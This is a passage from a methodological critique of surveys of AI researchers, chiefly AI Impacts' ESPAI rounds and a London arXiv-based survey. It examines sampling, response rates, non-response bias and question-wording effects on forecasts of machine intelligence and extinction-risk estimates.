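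The team found email addresses for 20,066 of these authors (92%) by searching the papers themselves, other AI publications and elsewhere. Of these, 1,607 bounced or failed, which left 18,459. About 15% of the authors were therefore lost before they could decide whether to take part. University addresses often lapse when their owners leave, so people who had recently changed jobs may be over-represented among the lost authors.

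Between 5 and 24 October 2023, the remaining authors received an announcement, an invitation and at least four reminders. The emails gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, which made it harder for people to opt in or out because of their views on it. But the emails linked to earlier ESPAI results and named some of the organisers, so a curious recipient could guess what the survey would ask. They still revealed much less than Müller and Bostrom's letter, which had named a forthcoming book on superintelligence.

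The team also tested the effect of payment by offering $50, or a donation of the same value, to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. Payment can also reduce bias, because $50 for a questionnaire with a median length of 16 minutes appeals to people who have no interest in the subject. In some countries the payment service could only make charitable donations, so the incentive was not equal everywhere.

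To keep the questionnaire short, the team showed most questions to only a random subset of the 2,778 respondents. Everyone received the question about extremely bad outcomes, and 2,704 people answered it. The three questions that specifically mentioned extinction or disempowerment received 1,321, 661 and 655 answers. Because the assignment was random, results from these smaller groups are noisier than those from the full sample but not more biased.

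Finally, the team removed faulty answers but kept the people who had given them. Some respondents, for example, had given a milestone a lower probability of arriving within 20 years than within ten, which is impossible. Filters for this and other faults removed roughly 1,350 of 17,793 answers about dates, or just under 8%. The team counted "never" as a forecast of 100 million years, whereas Müller and Bostrom had left such answers out of their medians.

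### The other ESPAI rounds

The 2016 and 2022 rounds invited only NeurIPS and ICML authors. In 2022, the team invited a random half of the previous year's authors because it was splitting the addresses evenly with another survey. Between June and August, 738 people responded, or 17% of those contacted, which implies about 4,300 invitations. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which the survey's leader, Katja Grace, posted in October 2025, the response rate was 8% to 9% before reminders went out. Reminders therefore brought in about half of the responses.

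AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. They received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after excluding those from people they had invited by mistake. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, gives the same date and a response rate of about a tenth, but two press reports of the same study are not independent evidence.

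The mistaken invitations account for 472 of the 2,052 responses, or 23%. Such errors can arise when a team matches names to addresses, because many researchers share a name. If the organisers had analysed all the responses, nearly a quarter of their "authors at leading venues" would have been people they had invited by mistake.

### The London survey and its label

In the London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues used a broader list. They collected papers posted on arXiv between January 2020 and 23 February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. Their corpus contained 165,226 names from 43,325 papers. They chose arXiv because it is popular with researchers in companies and the public sector, who may not publish in journals. From 20 June to 22 July 2024, they emailed a random sample of these authors, sent two reminders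 and offered no payment. They kept only completed questionnaires from people who had ticked a consent box, so the final dataset was smaller than the number of people who finished.

O'Donovan and colleagues describe their approach as similar to that of Bao and colleagues (2025), who drew names from Web of Science, a large index of academic publications, and wrote only to corresponding authors, who handle enquiries about a paper. Bao and colleagues received answers from 2,352 scientists, a response rate of 8%, and grouped them by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9%, saw both as high, compared with 21.2% in a parallel survey of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues infer from the similar response rates that inviting all authors instead of corresponding authors made a negligible difference. The inference is weak because the two surveys also drew names from different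 sources, and a lower response from junior authors could have offset a higher response from people in companies.

The sampling was "purposive" because O'Donovan and colleagues chose arXiv to reach people outside universities, and "convenience" because the people they invited decided for themselves whether to respond. The random draw affected only the step in between, the selection of whom to invite. Because of it, the 99,516 invited authors closely resemble the 65,710 who received no invitation, so leaving those people out caused no noticeable bias.

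The label also fits their stated aim of understanding in depth how researchers think about responsibility, which requires a varied sample more than exact proportions. It does not fit their best-known claim, that only 3% of AI researchers put existential risk first, because estimating a proportion requires further evidence about who declined.

The table below compares the main author surveys, apart from the 2016 ESPAI. Two of them, by Zhang and colleagues and by Michael and colleagues, appear in Grace and colleagues' review of earlier work.

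| Survey | Source of names | Invitations and payment | Responses | Response rate | Fieldwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2018 authors at NeurIPS or ICML | 2,652 | 524 | 20% | 2019 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 2021 authors at NeurIPS or ICML | A random half, about 4,300 | 738 | 17% | June–August 2022 |
| Michael and colleagues | Authors at computational linguistics conferences | Target population of 6,323 | 327 | 5% | 2022 |
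| ESPAI 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues | 18,459 working addresses; $50 or a donation | 2,778 | 15% | October 2023 |
| London survey | arXiv authors in four categories, 2020 to early 2024 | 99,516 drawn at random; no payment | 4,260 analysed | 7.6% | June–July 2024 |
| ESPAI 2024 | 2023 authors at six venues | 19,874 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | December 2024 |
| Bao and colleagues | Authors in Web of Science | Corresponding authors only | 2,352 | 8% | Published 2025 |

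### Why the response rates are not comparable

Survey teams calculate response rates differently. They may count as respondents everyone who opened the questionnaire, everyone who answered at least one question, everyone who finished, or everyone whose answers the team kept. They may then divide that count by the total number of addresses or by the number that worked.

O'Donovan and colleagues' 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the survey. They cite RR6, a standard definition from the American Association for Public Opinion Research that counts partly completed questionnaires as well as finished ones. But they analysed only finished ones, so the rate includes people whose answers did not affect the results. AI Impacts gives the London rate as 4%, which counts the 4,260 analysed cases, and compares it with the ESPAI's 15%. That comparison is also uneven, because the 15% counts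 everyone who answered any question and excludes dead addresses from the denominator.

Both teams published enough figures to compare the surveys more fairly. The percentages below are shares of all the addresses each team wrote to, 20,066 for the ESPAI and 99,516 for the London team.

| People counted | ESPAI 2023 | London survey |
|---|---|---|
| Opened or started the questionnaire | 3,270 (16.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
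| Finished it | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Remained in the data | 2,778 (13.8%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

Counting only completed questionnaires, the ESPAI's response rate was about two and a half times London's. AI Impacts' figures of 15% and 4% make it look more than three and a half times as high. The ESPAI's rate was clearly higher on any definition, and payment and extra reminders probably explain much of the difference. Its 2022 invitations had drawn responses from only 8% to 9% before any reminders, not far above the share of London's invited authors who eventually started the survey.

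Which survey has the higher response rate can depend on whether unfinished questionnaires count. The 2022 ESPAI had a response rate of 17%, compared with 15% for the 2023 round, but 73% of respondents finished in 2022 and 95% in 2023. About 12% of the people contacted in 2022 therefore completed the questionnaire, compared with about 14% in 2023.

The 2024 round raises a different problem, because a response rate should count only eligible people. Dividing the 1,580 analysed responses by all 19,874 addresses gives 8%, but the responses exclude people invited by mistake, while the addresses include them. If the same 23% of all addresses belonged to people invited by mistake, the rate among eligible authors would be 10% after all. If those people were less likely to respond, as seems plausible, they made up more than 23% of the addresses and the true rate was higher than 10%.

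AI Impacts defends its 15% response rate with an analysis from 2003, which found a median rate of 26% across 199 online surveys and predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The ESPAI therefore did reasonably well for its size, at least by the standards of twenty years earlier, but separate tests of non-response bias are needed to show whether the 15% who responded resembled the other 85%.

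### Who is missing from the lists

Coverage error distorts a result only if the people missing from the list hold different opinions, and its size depends on which population the reader has in mind. If the 2023 ESPAI describes only people who had published at six venues the year before, its list is nearly complete, apart from the 15% of authors whom the team could not reach. Among respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. To keep coverage separate from non-response, we can assume that the same share of all the authors the team reached would have done so. The median for the whole list would then fall below 5% only if fewer than about 6% of the unreachable authors would give that outcome at least a 5% chance, which is hard to believe.

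Readers usually take the result to describe AI researchers in general, but the ESPAI's list is far from a complete list of them. Its 21,800 names equal 13% of the 165,226 authors in London's corpus, so at least 87% of that corpus is outside the list. By the same arithmetic, the median for the whole corpus would fall below 5% if fewer than about 49% of those other authors gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. That threshold is nine percentage points below the share among authors at leading conferences, and a difference of that size is plausible.

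When the ESPAI expanded from two venues to six, Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four added venues, two of which, AAAI and IJCAI, cover a wider range of topics, held similar opinions to those from NeurIPS and ICML. This suggests that the exact choice of academic venue matters little. The comparison can't show whether people who publish at none of the six would agree, because the survey didn't invite them.

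According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 round think their sample probably under-represents researchers at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, because these companies have been publishing less and less at the six venues. London's use of arXiv only partly addresses this. It brings in company researchers who post papers there without presenting them at a conference, and 23% of the survey's respondents worked in industry or government. But it still misses researchers whose companies keep their work secret.

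This gap hardly affects estimates of what the average researcher thinks. Suppose that 3,000 researchers at frontier companies are missing from a population of 165,000. Even if the share holding some view were 50 percentage points higher among them than among everyone else, including them would raise the overall figure by less than one point. But the gap is a serious problem for anyone who wants the opinions of the people who work on the newest systems before others see them.

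Interviews with company staff can't fill the gap. In the autumn of 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research published conversations with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50%. But SMARTmania reports that Palisade found people through its own contacts, that those who agreed to take part were mostly people with something to say, and that safety teams are over-represented. The interviews show that some people with inside knowledge are very worried, but they can't establish what a typical employee of these companies believes.

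Engineers who build and run AI systems without writing papers are missing from every list in the table. This counts as an error only if "AI researcher" means someone who works on the technology, rather than someone who publishes. The London questionnaire also excluded people who don't read English, although O'Donovan and colleagues note that the people they sampled had published in English. Respondents named 92 countries of work, but 11% of those who gave a country worked in the United Kingdom and only 8% in China. The list of authors sampled, their email addresses, the language of the questionnaire and a greater willingness to answer a British university could each have contributed to this difference.

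The period a list covers also affects who is invited. The ESPAI uses a single year of publications, so it misses active researchers who published nothing at its venues that year. London's list spans more than four years, so it includes more of these researchers, but also authors who have since left research.

### Who is on the lists without being a specialist

A list can also include people outside the target population. One co-authored paper was enough to qualify for the London survey. Its four categories include work by scientists from other fields who apply AI tools and by social scientists who study AI. Among its respondents, 75% said their job mostly involved AI, 20% said somewhat and 4.7% said slightly, while 32 people said not at all. A reader who takes "AI researchers" to mean specialists might suspect that including the other quarter lowered the share worried about existential risk.

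Including non-specialists could not have lowered the share naming existential risk by much. If specialists also made up 75% of those who answered the question about their chief worry, the share among specialists would be at most 4%, compared with 3% overall, even if no non-specialist named existential risk. Non-specialists could have a larger effect on questions where opinion is more evenly divided.

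The ESPAI invites people who have published in selective, peer-reviewed venues, which excludes most casual users of AI. But Grace and colleagues acknowledge that these specialists in AI research may lack forecasting skills or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI's development. Someone may have published at NeurIPS on a narrow problem in computer vision and never thought about when machines will outperform humans at every task. Inviting only people who study AI's long-term effects would bring more relevant knowledge but also, as in the surveys of conference audiences, more people who chose the subject because it worried them.

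Two surveys can use almost the same list of authors and still get different answers. Zhang and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019, between the first two ESPAI rounds, which drew on the same conferences. Their median respondent gave a 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence, while the ESPAI median was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. The choice of venues can't explain this difference, nor can a steady change in opinion, because the 2019 figure is lower than those before and after it. The surveys also differed in which invited authors responded and how the two teams asked their questions.

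## Who answers and who declines

The argument over who answers these surveys has centred on the 2023 ESPAI, whose results led to headlines about a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Critics suspect that the survey drew too many worried researchers, and AI Impacts has published a detailed defence. Selection could have inflated the result in two ways. Worried researchers may have been unusually keen to answer, or dismissive researchers may have been unusually likely to decline, and evidence against one explanation often doesn't count against the other.

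### The critics

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was among the authors AI Impacts invited to take its 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them take the perspective of people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will one day exist, which not every researcher accepts. Like Dreyfus a decade earlier, he declined because he held the kind of opinion the survey was trying to measure.

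Two other researchers in the same article reacted differently. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam thinks the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction, but he took part and later regretted it, so his answers are presumably in the data. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that the survey attracted junior people, who get less email, and people keen to make their voices heard. Three cases can't show how common each reaction was, but they show that a critic may still respond and that someone may decline for reasons that have little to do with the subject.

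Some computer scientists distrust the results because their colleagues don't seem this worried. The objection deserves some weight, since a professor may know the views of dozens of people who never fill in questionnaires. But a circle of colleagues is a convenience sample too, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may never mention it at work. The ESPAI's respondents were not uniformly alarmed either. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". In the full sample, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. A colleague who sounds sceptical could easily have been among the respondents whose median estimate was 5%.

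Critics also point to AI Impacts' funding, some of which came from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. The funding could bias the sample if invited researchers knew about it and it affected whether they responded. AI Impacts replies that it paid much of the money to respondents in order to reduce non-response bias.

### Interest in the subject and the decision to respond

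Survey researchers have long studied whether people are more likely to answer questionnaires on subjects that interest them. According to leverage-salience theory, people differ in how much weight they give to features of a survey request, such as topic, length or payment, and each feature affects the decision more when the invitation makes it prominent. Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004), in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, tested the theory in an experiment with five survey topics, varied incentives, and five populations whose known characteristics suggested what would interest them. They expected people to cooperate more often when the topic interested them, money to narrow this difference, and the remaining difference to bias the survey's main results.

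*Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics* (2026) notes in its literature review that later researchers generally accept that interest in a topic makes people more likely to take part. In *The role of topic interest and topic salience*, Keusch cites a German study in which 92% of 2,000 respondents called an interesting topic an important or very important reason for answering a survey. That figure is itself subject to this bias, because it comes from people who had agreed to answer a survey about surveys. He also cites earlier work in which interest in the topic named in an email's subject line strongly influenced whether people opened or deleted the message.

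The theory supports AI Impacts' decisions to keep risk out of the invitation and to pay respondents. But the future of AI still interests some researchers more than others. Someone who expects AI to cure every disease may be as keen to answer as someone who expects it to kill everyone. If both respond at the same high rate, the survey will exaggerate how many researchers hold strong views, but not necessarily how many are pessimists.

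A low response rate doesn't show how strong such selection is. Some medical journals ask for a response rate of at least 60%, which no recent survey of AI researchers has reached. In 2008, however, Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva compared 59 studies that had some means of measuring non-response bias, and found that the non-response rate explained only about 11% of the variation in bias. One question in a survey can have a large bias while another has almost none. The ESPAI's higher response rate is therefore only weak evidence that it is more accurate than the London survey, and either survey could still be biased.

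### People who opened the questionnaire

AI Impacts' first defence is that few people left after seeing the questions. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 questionnaire, 492, or about 15%, answered nothing. People could view three pages before they had to answer anything, and only the third page mentioned extinction. Some of the 492 may have shared Dietterich's objections, while others may have opened the link on a phone and never returned.

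About 1,563 of the 2,704 people who answered the question about extremely bad outcomes put the chance at 5% or more. In the worst case, where all 492 people who left would have answered below 5%, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%, and the median would drop just below 5%. Nearly 460 of the 492 would have had to answer that way to move the median that far, which is unlikely if many of them ran out of time. AI Impacts is right that this group leaves limited room for bias, but even limited bias could push the median below 5% and change the headline result.

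Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, and they skipped few questions. They could not skip the question about extremely bad outcomes, so anyone who rejected its premise had to give probabilities anyway or abandon the survey. At most 74 people abandoned it before answering that question. Even if all of them would have given such outcomes a probability below 5%, the share giving at least 5% would still be 56%.

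AI Impacts also infers that few researchers avoided the survey because they expected questions about extinction, since others would then have quit on reaching them, and hardly anyone did. The inference is weaker than it looks. *Dropouts on the Web* describes how people's reasons for starting a survey, such as an incentive or an interest in the topic, continue to influence them early on, before fatigue and boredom build up. People who have accepted $50 for a quarter of an hour's work have a good reason to continue past a question they dislike. Van Erven took part despite his objections, so completing the survey isn't a sign of approval. The inference also can't be made for the 2022 round, in which more than a quarter of respondents stopped early.

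The larger uncertainty is about the roughly 15,200 authors, out of 18,459 with working addresses, who never opened the questionnaire. They make up 97% of the non-respondents, and low drop-out among people who opened it isn't evidence about the views of those who didn't. But unless those who didn't open it already knew the survey or followed the links in the email, they had less information than Dietterich on which to base a refusal.

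### How much thought respondents had given to the subject

AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 10.3% chose "a great deal", the option for those with a particular interest in the topic. AI Impacts treats this figure as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who work on preventing an AI catastrophe. It concedes that such people were probably more likely to respond, since a handful of them wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation.

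Even if everyone in the 10.3% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%, and the organisers removed them all, 53% of the remaining respondents would still have given at least 5%, so the median would still be at least 5%. An influx of committed safety researchers therefore can't account for the headline figure. But "a great deal" is a narrow category. "A lot" was for people who had thought about the matter enough to have their own views, and 1,113 people, or roughly two in five, chose one of these two options. People who don't work on AI safety can also find a survey about AI's future more appealing than their colleagues do.

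AI Impacts' strongest evidence on this point comes from respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little". The survey's examples for these options were that the subject had come up in conversation a few times, or that the respondent couldn't remember thinking about it. It is hard to see why a long-standing fear of AI would have led such people to respond. Yet they gave a median of 5% for human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, the same as the whole sample, so an excess of worried respondents can't explain that figure.

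This answers the suspicion that worried people joined in unusual numbers, but dismissive people may still have stayed away. Some of them would belong to the low-thought group, because a researcher can decide within seconds that a question about extinction is silly. AI Impacts can reasonably reply that people who have barely considered a subject seldom have strong enough views on it to turn down $50. But that reply doesn't apply to researchers who have thought about AI catastrophe at length and rejected it as a distraction, as Dietterich and van Erven seem to have done. These researchers wouldn't be in the low-thought group even if they took part, so that group's answers can't show whether many of them are missing.

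The answers of people who had thought more are harder to interpret, partly because the published tables appear to contain an error. This group's median for extinction or disempowerment was 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. On the broader question about extremely bad outcomes, one table in the paper by Grace and colleagues shows that 34% of people who had thought little gave more than 10%, compared with 71% of those who had thought a lot or a great deal. Another table gives the latter group a median of 5% on the same question, which is impossible if 71% gave more than 10%. The first table also shows that only 41% of this group gave more than 10% to an extremely good outcome, although their median for that was 15%. Swapping the 71% and the 41% would resolve both contradictions.

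The corrected figures would also fit the rest of the data. Across the whole sample, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If the printed 71% were right, only about 3% of those who had thought "a moderate amount" could have given that answer, far fewer than among those who had thought less or those who had thought more. If the figure is 41%, the middle group's share is about 37%, between the other two. The mistake matters because it makes thinking more about AI's social impacts appear to go with much greater pessimism, when the corrected figures suggest only a slight difference.

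If the correction is right, over-representation of interested people had little effect on this result. If people who had thought a lot or a great deal responded at twice the rate of everyone else, giving each of their answers half the weight would lower the share of respondents who put an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more from 38% to about 37%. With the uncorrected 71%, the same adjustment would lower the share to around 30%. Grace and colleagues also point out that thinking about a danger may make people worry, and that worrying may make them think about it.

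### Comparisons with authors who did not respond

Mitchell's guess about junior researchers can be checked against public information about authors' careers. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) used academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar to look up 406 respondents from the 2016 round and a random sample of 399 authors who had not responded. They concluded that the two groups differed little in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin.

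Their own table shows larger differences than that summary suggests. Non-respondents averaged 4,528 citations and 11.1 years in the field, compared with 2,741 citations and 8.6 years for respondents. Women made up 10.0% of non-respondents and 5.4% of respondents. All three differences were statistically significant, while the differences by region were not. Mitchell was therefore broadly right about who answers, at least in 2016. But neither citations nor seniority predicted when respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task, so the shortage of senior people probably had little effect on the forecast dates.

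For the 2023 round, the team compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The table below shows the groups with the largest gaps between the two samples and what the survey found about their opinions.

| Group | How well represented among respondents | How the group's answers compared | Probable effect on the reported level of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common as among non-respondents | Same 5% median as academics | Little |
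| Women | 66% as common as among non-respondents | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad | Slightly too high |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | Responded at 69% of the overall rate | 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, against 58% of everyone | Little |
| People from Asia | Responded at 84% of the overall rate | Median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, against 5% for North Americans and Europeans | Slightly too low |

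The last row shows the opinions of people with undergraduate degrees from Asia. AI Impacts' methodology FAQ gives the 84% for the same group, but the journal article gives it for "people in Asia". The two also describe the 66% figure for women differently. The FAQ calls it a fraction of the base rate (the response rate of everyone invited), while the article compares respondents with non-respondents. The discrepancy is minor, because with an overall response rate of 15%, the article's version implies that women responded at about 70% of the base rate. The estimate is rough, since only about one in ten people in either sample was a woman.

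None of these imbalances could have changed the result much. If women made up 10% of the authors and 7% of the respondents, and if the share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance were 20 points lower among women than among men, correcting the imbalance would lower the overall share by less than one point. Correcting the shortage of people with Asian degrees would raise it. Among the measures of seniority, time in the field shows the largest gap. Of the respondents who had spent at least 20 years in their area, 48% gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance, ten points below the figure for the whole sample. If this group made up 10% of the authors and 5% of the respondents, correcting the imbalance would lower the overall share by about half a point.

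These comparisons rule out a large bias caused by gender, region, employer or citations. They are much less informative about bias in opinion, because opinion may still affect who responds within each group, a problem that also limits weighting. A match on a trait is less informative when that trait is only weakly related to opinion. Citations were only weakly related to respondents' views on extremely bad outcomes, so a sample could have the right number of highly cited authors and still contain too few sceptics.

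### Reasons for declining

AI Impacts has also tried to find out why people decline. In 2024 it added a link where they could give a reason, and 12 of the thousands who didn't take part used it. Two of the 12 declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One mentioned advocacy for slowing AI progress, and the other mentioned attention going to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. AI Impacts suggests, based on these responses, that something like 10% of non-respondents could have declined because of their opinions. It thinks the true share is probably lower and says the effect on the results would be small in any case.

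Two out of 12 is 17%, but with so few answers the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 2% and 48%, even if the 12 had been a random sample. A study of non-respondents also needs most of them to reply, as was true of Müller and Bostrom's follow-up of 28 people. AI Impacts notes that "don't have time" can conceal an opinion, because a person who thought the subject important might have found the time.

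The 2023 data offer a way to test the claim that the effect would be small. Some non-respondents may have stayed away because they dismiss the risk. Suppose all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome less than 5%, and the other non-respondents think like the respondents. If the dismissive group is 10% of non-respondents, 53% of all invited authors would give at least 5%, and the median would not fall below 5%. If it is about 16%, or 2,500 people, the share would fall to 50%, and any larger group would take the median below 5%. The published median is therefore quite sensitive to refusals of this kind. The distribution of opinion is less sensitive, since a drop from the respondents' 58% to 50% would still leave half of the field taking the possibility seriously.

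Recognising the organisers could affect whether worried and dismissive researchers respond. In 2022, AI Impacts sent invitations with different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University, the Future of Humanity Institute and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Response rates were similar across the combinations, and the differences looked no greater than chance. AI Impacts acknowledges that this was not a careful experiment, because it changed other parts of the email at the same time. Response rates alone cannot rule out bias, since a logo that attracted 50 sympathisers and put off 50 sceptics would bias the answers without changing the rate. To detect that, the organisers would also have to compare the answers given under each logo.

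AI Impacts also observes that the 2016 survey had the same 5% median, when few researchers had heard of the organisation. This is reasonable evidence against recognition as the main cause, but weaker evidence against other kinds of selection, which could have been present in both rounds. Zhang and colleagues found a lower median in 2019, which suggests that agreement between ESPAI rounds may partly reflect shared methods.

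### How large the bias could be

The most cautious approach is to assume nothing about the people who didn't respond. If a fraction *r* of those invited responded and a fraction *q* of respondents hold a view, the true share must lie between two limits:

*r* × *q* ≤ true share ≤ *r* × *q* + (1 − *r*)

The share of all invited people who hold a view is lowest if no non-respondent holds it and highest if all of them do. With a response rate of 15%, and 58% of respondents who gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, the share among all invited authors could be anywhere from about 9% to 94%. In the London survey, 3,718 of the 99,516 people invited named a chief worry, so the share who would put existential risk first could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%.

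These limits are correct but too wide to be useful, and nobody in the dispute believes either extreme. A better question is how much more likely one group would have to be to respond for the 58% result to be off by a given amount. The next table gives these figures, holding the overall response rate at 15%. The last column gives the size of a perfectly random sample that would typically be off by as much.

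| Response rate of people who would give at least 5% | Response rate of everyone else | Ratio | True share giving at least 5% | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.8% | 17.2% | 0.8 | 63% | about 80 |
| 16.6% | 13.3% | 1.25 | 52% | about 80 |
| 18.2% | 12.1% | 1.5 | 48% | about 25 |
| 21.4% | 10.7% | 2 | 41% | about 8 |
| 27.8% | 9.3% | 3 | 31% | about 3 |

The same comparison can start from Meng's correlation ρ between responding and opinion. Setting the squared error in his identity equal to that of a random sample gives the effective sample size:

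effective sample size = *f* / ((1 − *f*) × ρ²)

where *f* is the share of the invited authors who responded. If ρ is 0.05, the ESPAI's 2,778 respondents are worth about 70 random answers, and the London survey's 4,260 are worth about 18. A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible, but for the ESPAI's 58% result it means that about 17% of the people who would give at least 5% responded, compared with 13% of the others. The resulting error is about six percentage points.

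Nobody has observed this correlation in either survey, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same in both. Because the London survey had a lower response rate, a correlation of 0.05 requires a greater imbalance there. For the 3% who named existential risk, that correlation would mean that people with this worry were about four times as likely to answer as everyone else, and that the true share was 0.8%. A correlation of −0.05 would mean that they were about a quarter as likely to answer, and that the true share was 11%. If we instead assume that the ratio of response rates is the same in both surveys, the London survey is no longer at a disadvantage. On a question that divides researchers evenly, a ratio of 1.27 would make either survey about as accurate as a random sample of 70 answers.

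For the ESPAI, a ratio between about 0.8 and 1.5 seems plausible, though this is a judgement. The groups in the demographic comparison responded at between roughly 65% and 84% of the overall rate, but they were defined by career and background, which probably affect how busy people are or how they treat unfamiliar emails. An opinion about extinction should have a weaker effect when the invitation doesn't mention the subject and offers $50. Most non-respondents never opened the questionnaire, and how much people had thought about AI's impacts seems to have been only loosely related to how likely they considered an extremely bad outcome. The range extends further above one than below it because the survey had become well known by 2023 and some of its critics had considered reasons for refusing.

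Within this range, between 48% and 63% of the invited authors would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance in October 2023. The exact median could be somewhat below 5%, but about half of these authors would still have put the chance that high. None of the checks suggests the kind of selection that a much larger error would require. For the true share to be only 10%, about 87% of the authors who held this view would have had to respond, compared with 7% of the rest. An unsolicited email with a vague subject is very unlikely to have achieved an 87% response rate.

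The London survey is harder to judge because, as AI Impacts points out, O'Donovan and colleagues do not appear to report any attempt to measure non-response bias. AI Impacts is defending a competing survey, but the criticism is fair. Without a comparison of respondents and non-respondents, there is less basis for estimating the range of possible bias. Even so, if self-selection were of ordinary size, existential risk would still be the chief worry of only a small minority.

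## Experiments with question wording and answer format

Self-selection may have shifted the ESPAI's result on extremely bad outcomes by as much as ten percentage points, but question format had a larger effect on the survey's best-known forecast. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when it would be feasible for unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents who had to supply dates put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who had to supply probabilities put it 34 years away.

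A change in answers caused by wording or format is a framing effect, and a survey team can measure one by assigning the versions at random. Suppose that each respondent would give the answer *a* to one version and *b* to the other, although the team only ever sees one of the two. Random assignment makes each group a fair sample of all the respondents, so apart from chance,

mean answer to version A − mean answer to version B = average of (*a* − *b*) over all respondents

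As in Field's experiment with warning texts, self-selection doesn't bias this comparison, although the effect may be larger or smaller among people who declined the survey. The comparison would be unreliable if more people dropped out after seeing one version than the other, but few ESPAI respondents skipped questions. The experiment also can't show which version measures people's beliefs more accurately.

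### Dates or probabilities

In the "fixed-probabilities" format, respondents said how many years would pass before the chance of HLMI reached 10%, 50% and 90%. In the "fixed-years" format, they gave the chance that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The team randomly assigned each respondent one format for the whole survey. The analysis used 875 answers in the first format and 837 in the second.

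The figures of 17 and 34 years come from curves that the team fitted to each person's answers and then averaged. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the median answers before this processing. The second row covers a similar question about occupations.

| Question | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance at the longest date offered |
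|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 5, 20 and 50 | 10% | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
| All occupations | 40, 70 and 100 | 0% | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

For all tasks, the raw answers show the same twofold difference, so the curve-fitting didn't create it. The median date for a 50% chance was 20 years away when respondents were asked for a date, while in the fixed-years format the median probability reached 50% only at 40 years. The 2016 and 2022 rounds also produced later forecasts in the fixed-years format.

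One possible reason is that respondents who must name a date for a 90% chance have to accept that the chance will get that high, or else write "never", while those who give probabilities for three dates can leave most of the probability unassigned. Grace and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The published forecast of 2047 combines nearly equal numbers of answers from the two formats. It would have been about 2040 if the team had used only fixed probabilities, and about 2057 if it had used only fixed years. Müller and Bostrom also asked for dates, so the fairest comparison for their forecasts is with the half of the ESPAI sample that was asked for dates, though the two surveys define the machine differently.

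### Four ways to ask about catastrophe

Changing the wording had less effect on the estimates of catastrophe. The team randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table below compares these with the question about extremely bad outcomes.

| What the respondent had to estimate | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
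|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome if HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues write in one passage that these shares of respondents gave "greater than" 10%, but in the abstract and a chart they write "at least" 10%. Only "at least" fits the medians, because if 51% of respondents had answered the question about control with more than 10%, its median would have been above 10%.

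The median doubled from 5% for the general question to 10% for the question about control, but chance could account for the difference. Because respondents favour round numbers, the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share giving at least 10% passes one half. That share was only four percentage points higher for the question about control, and the margin of error on the difference is nearly five points. Even so, the question about control should have received lower answers, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine.

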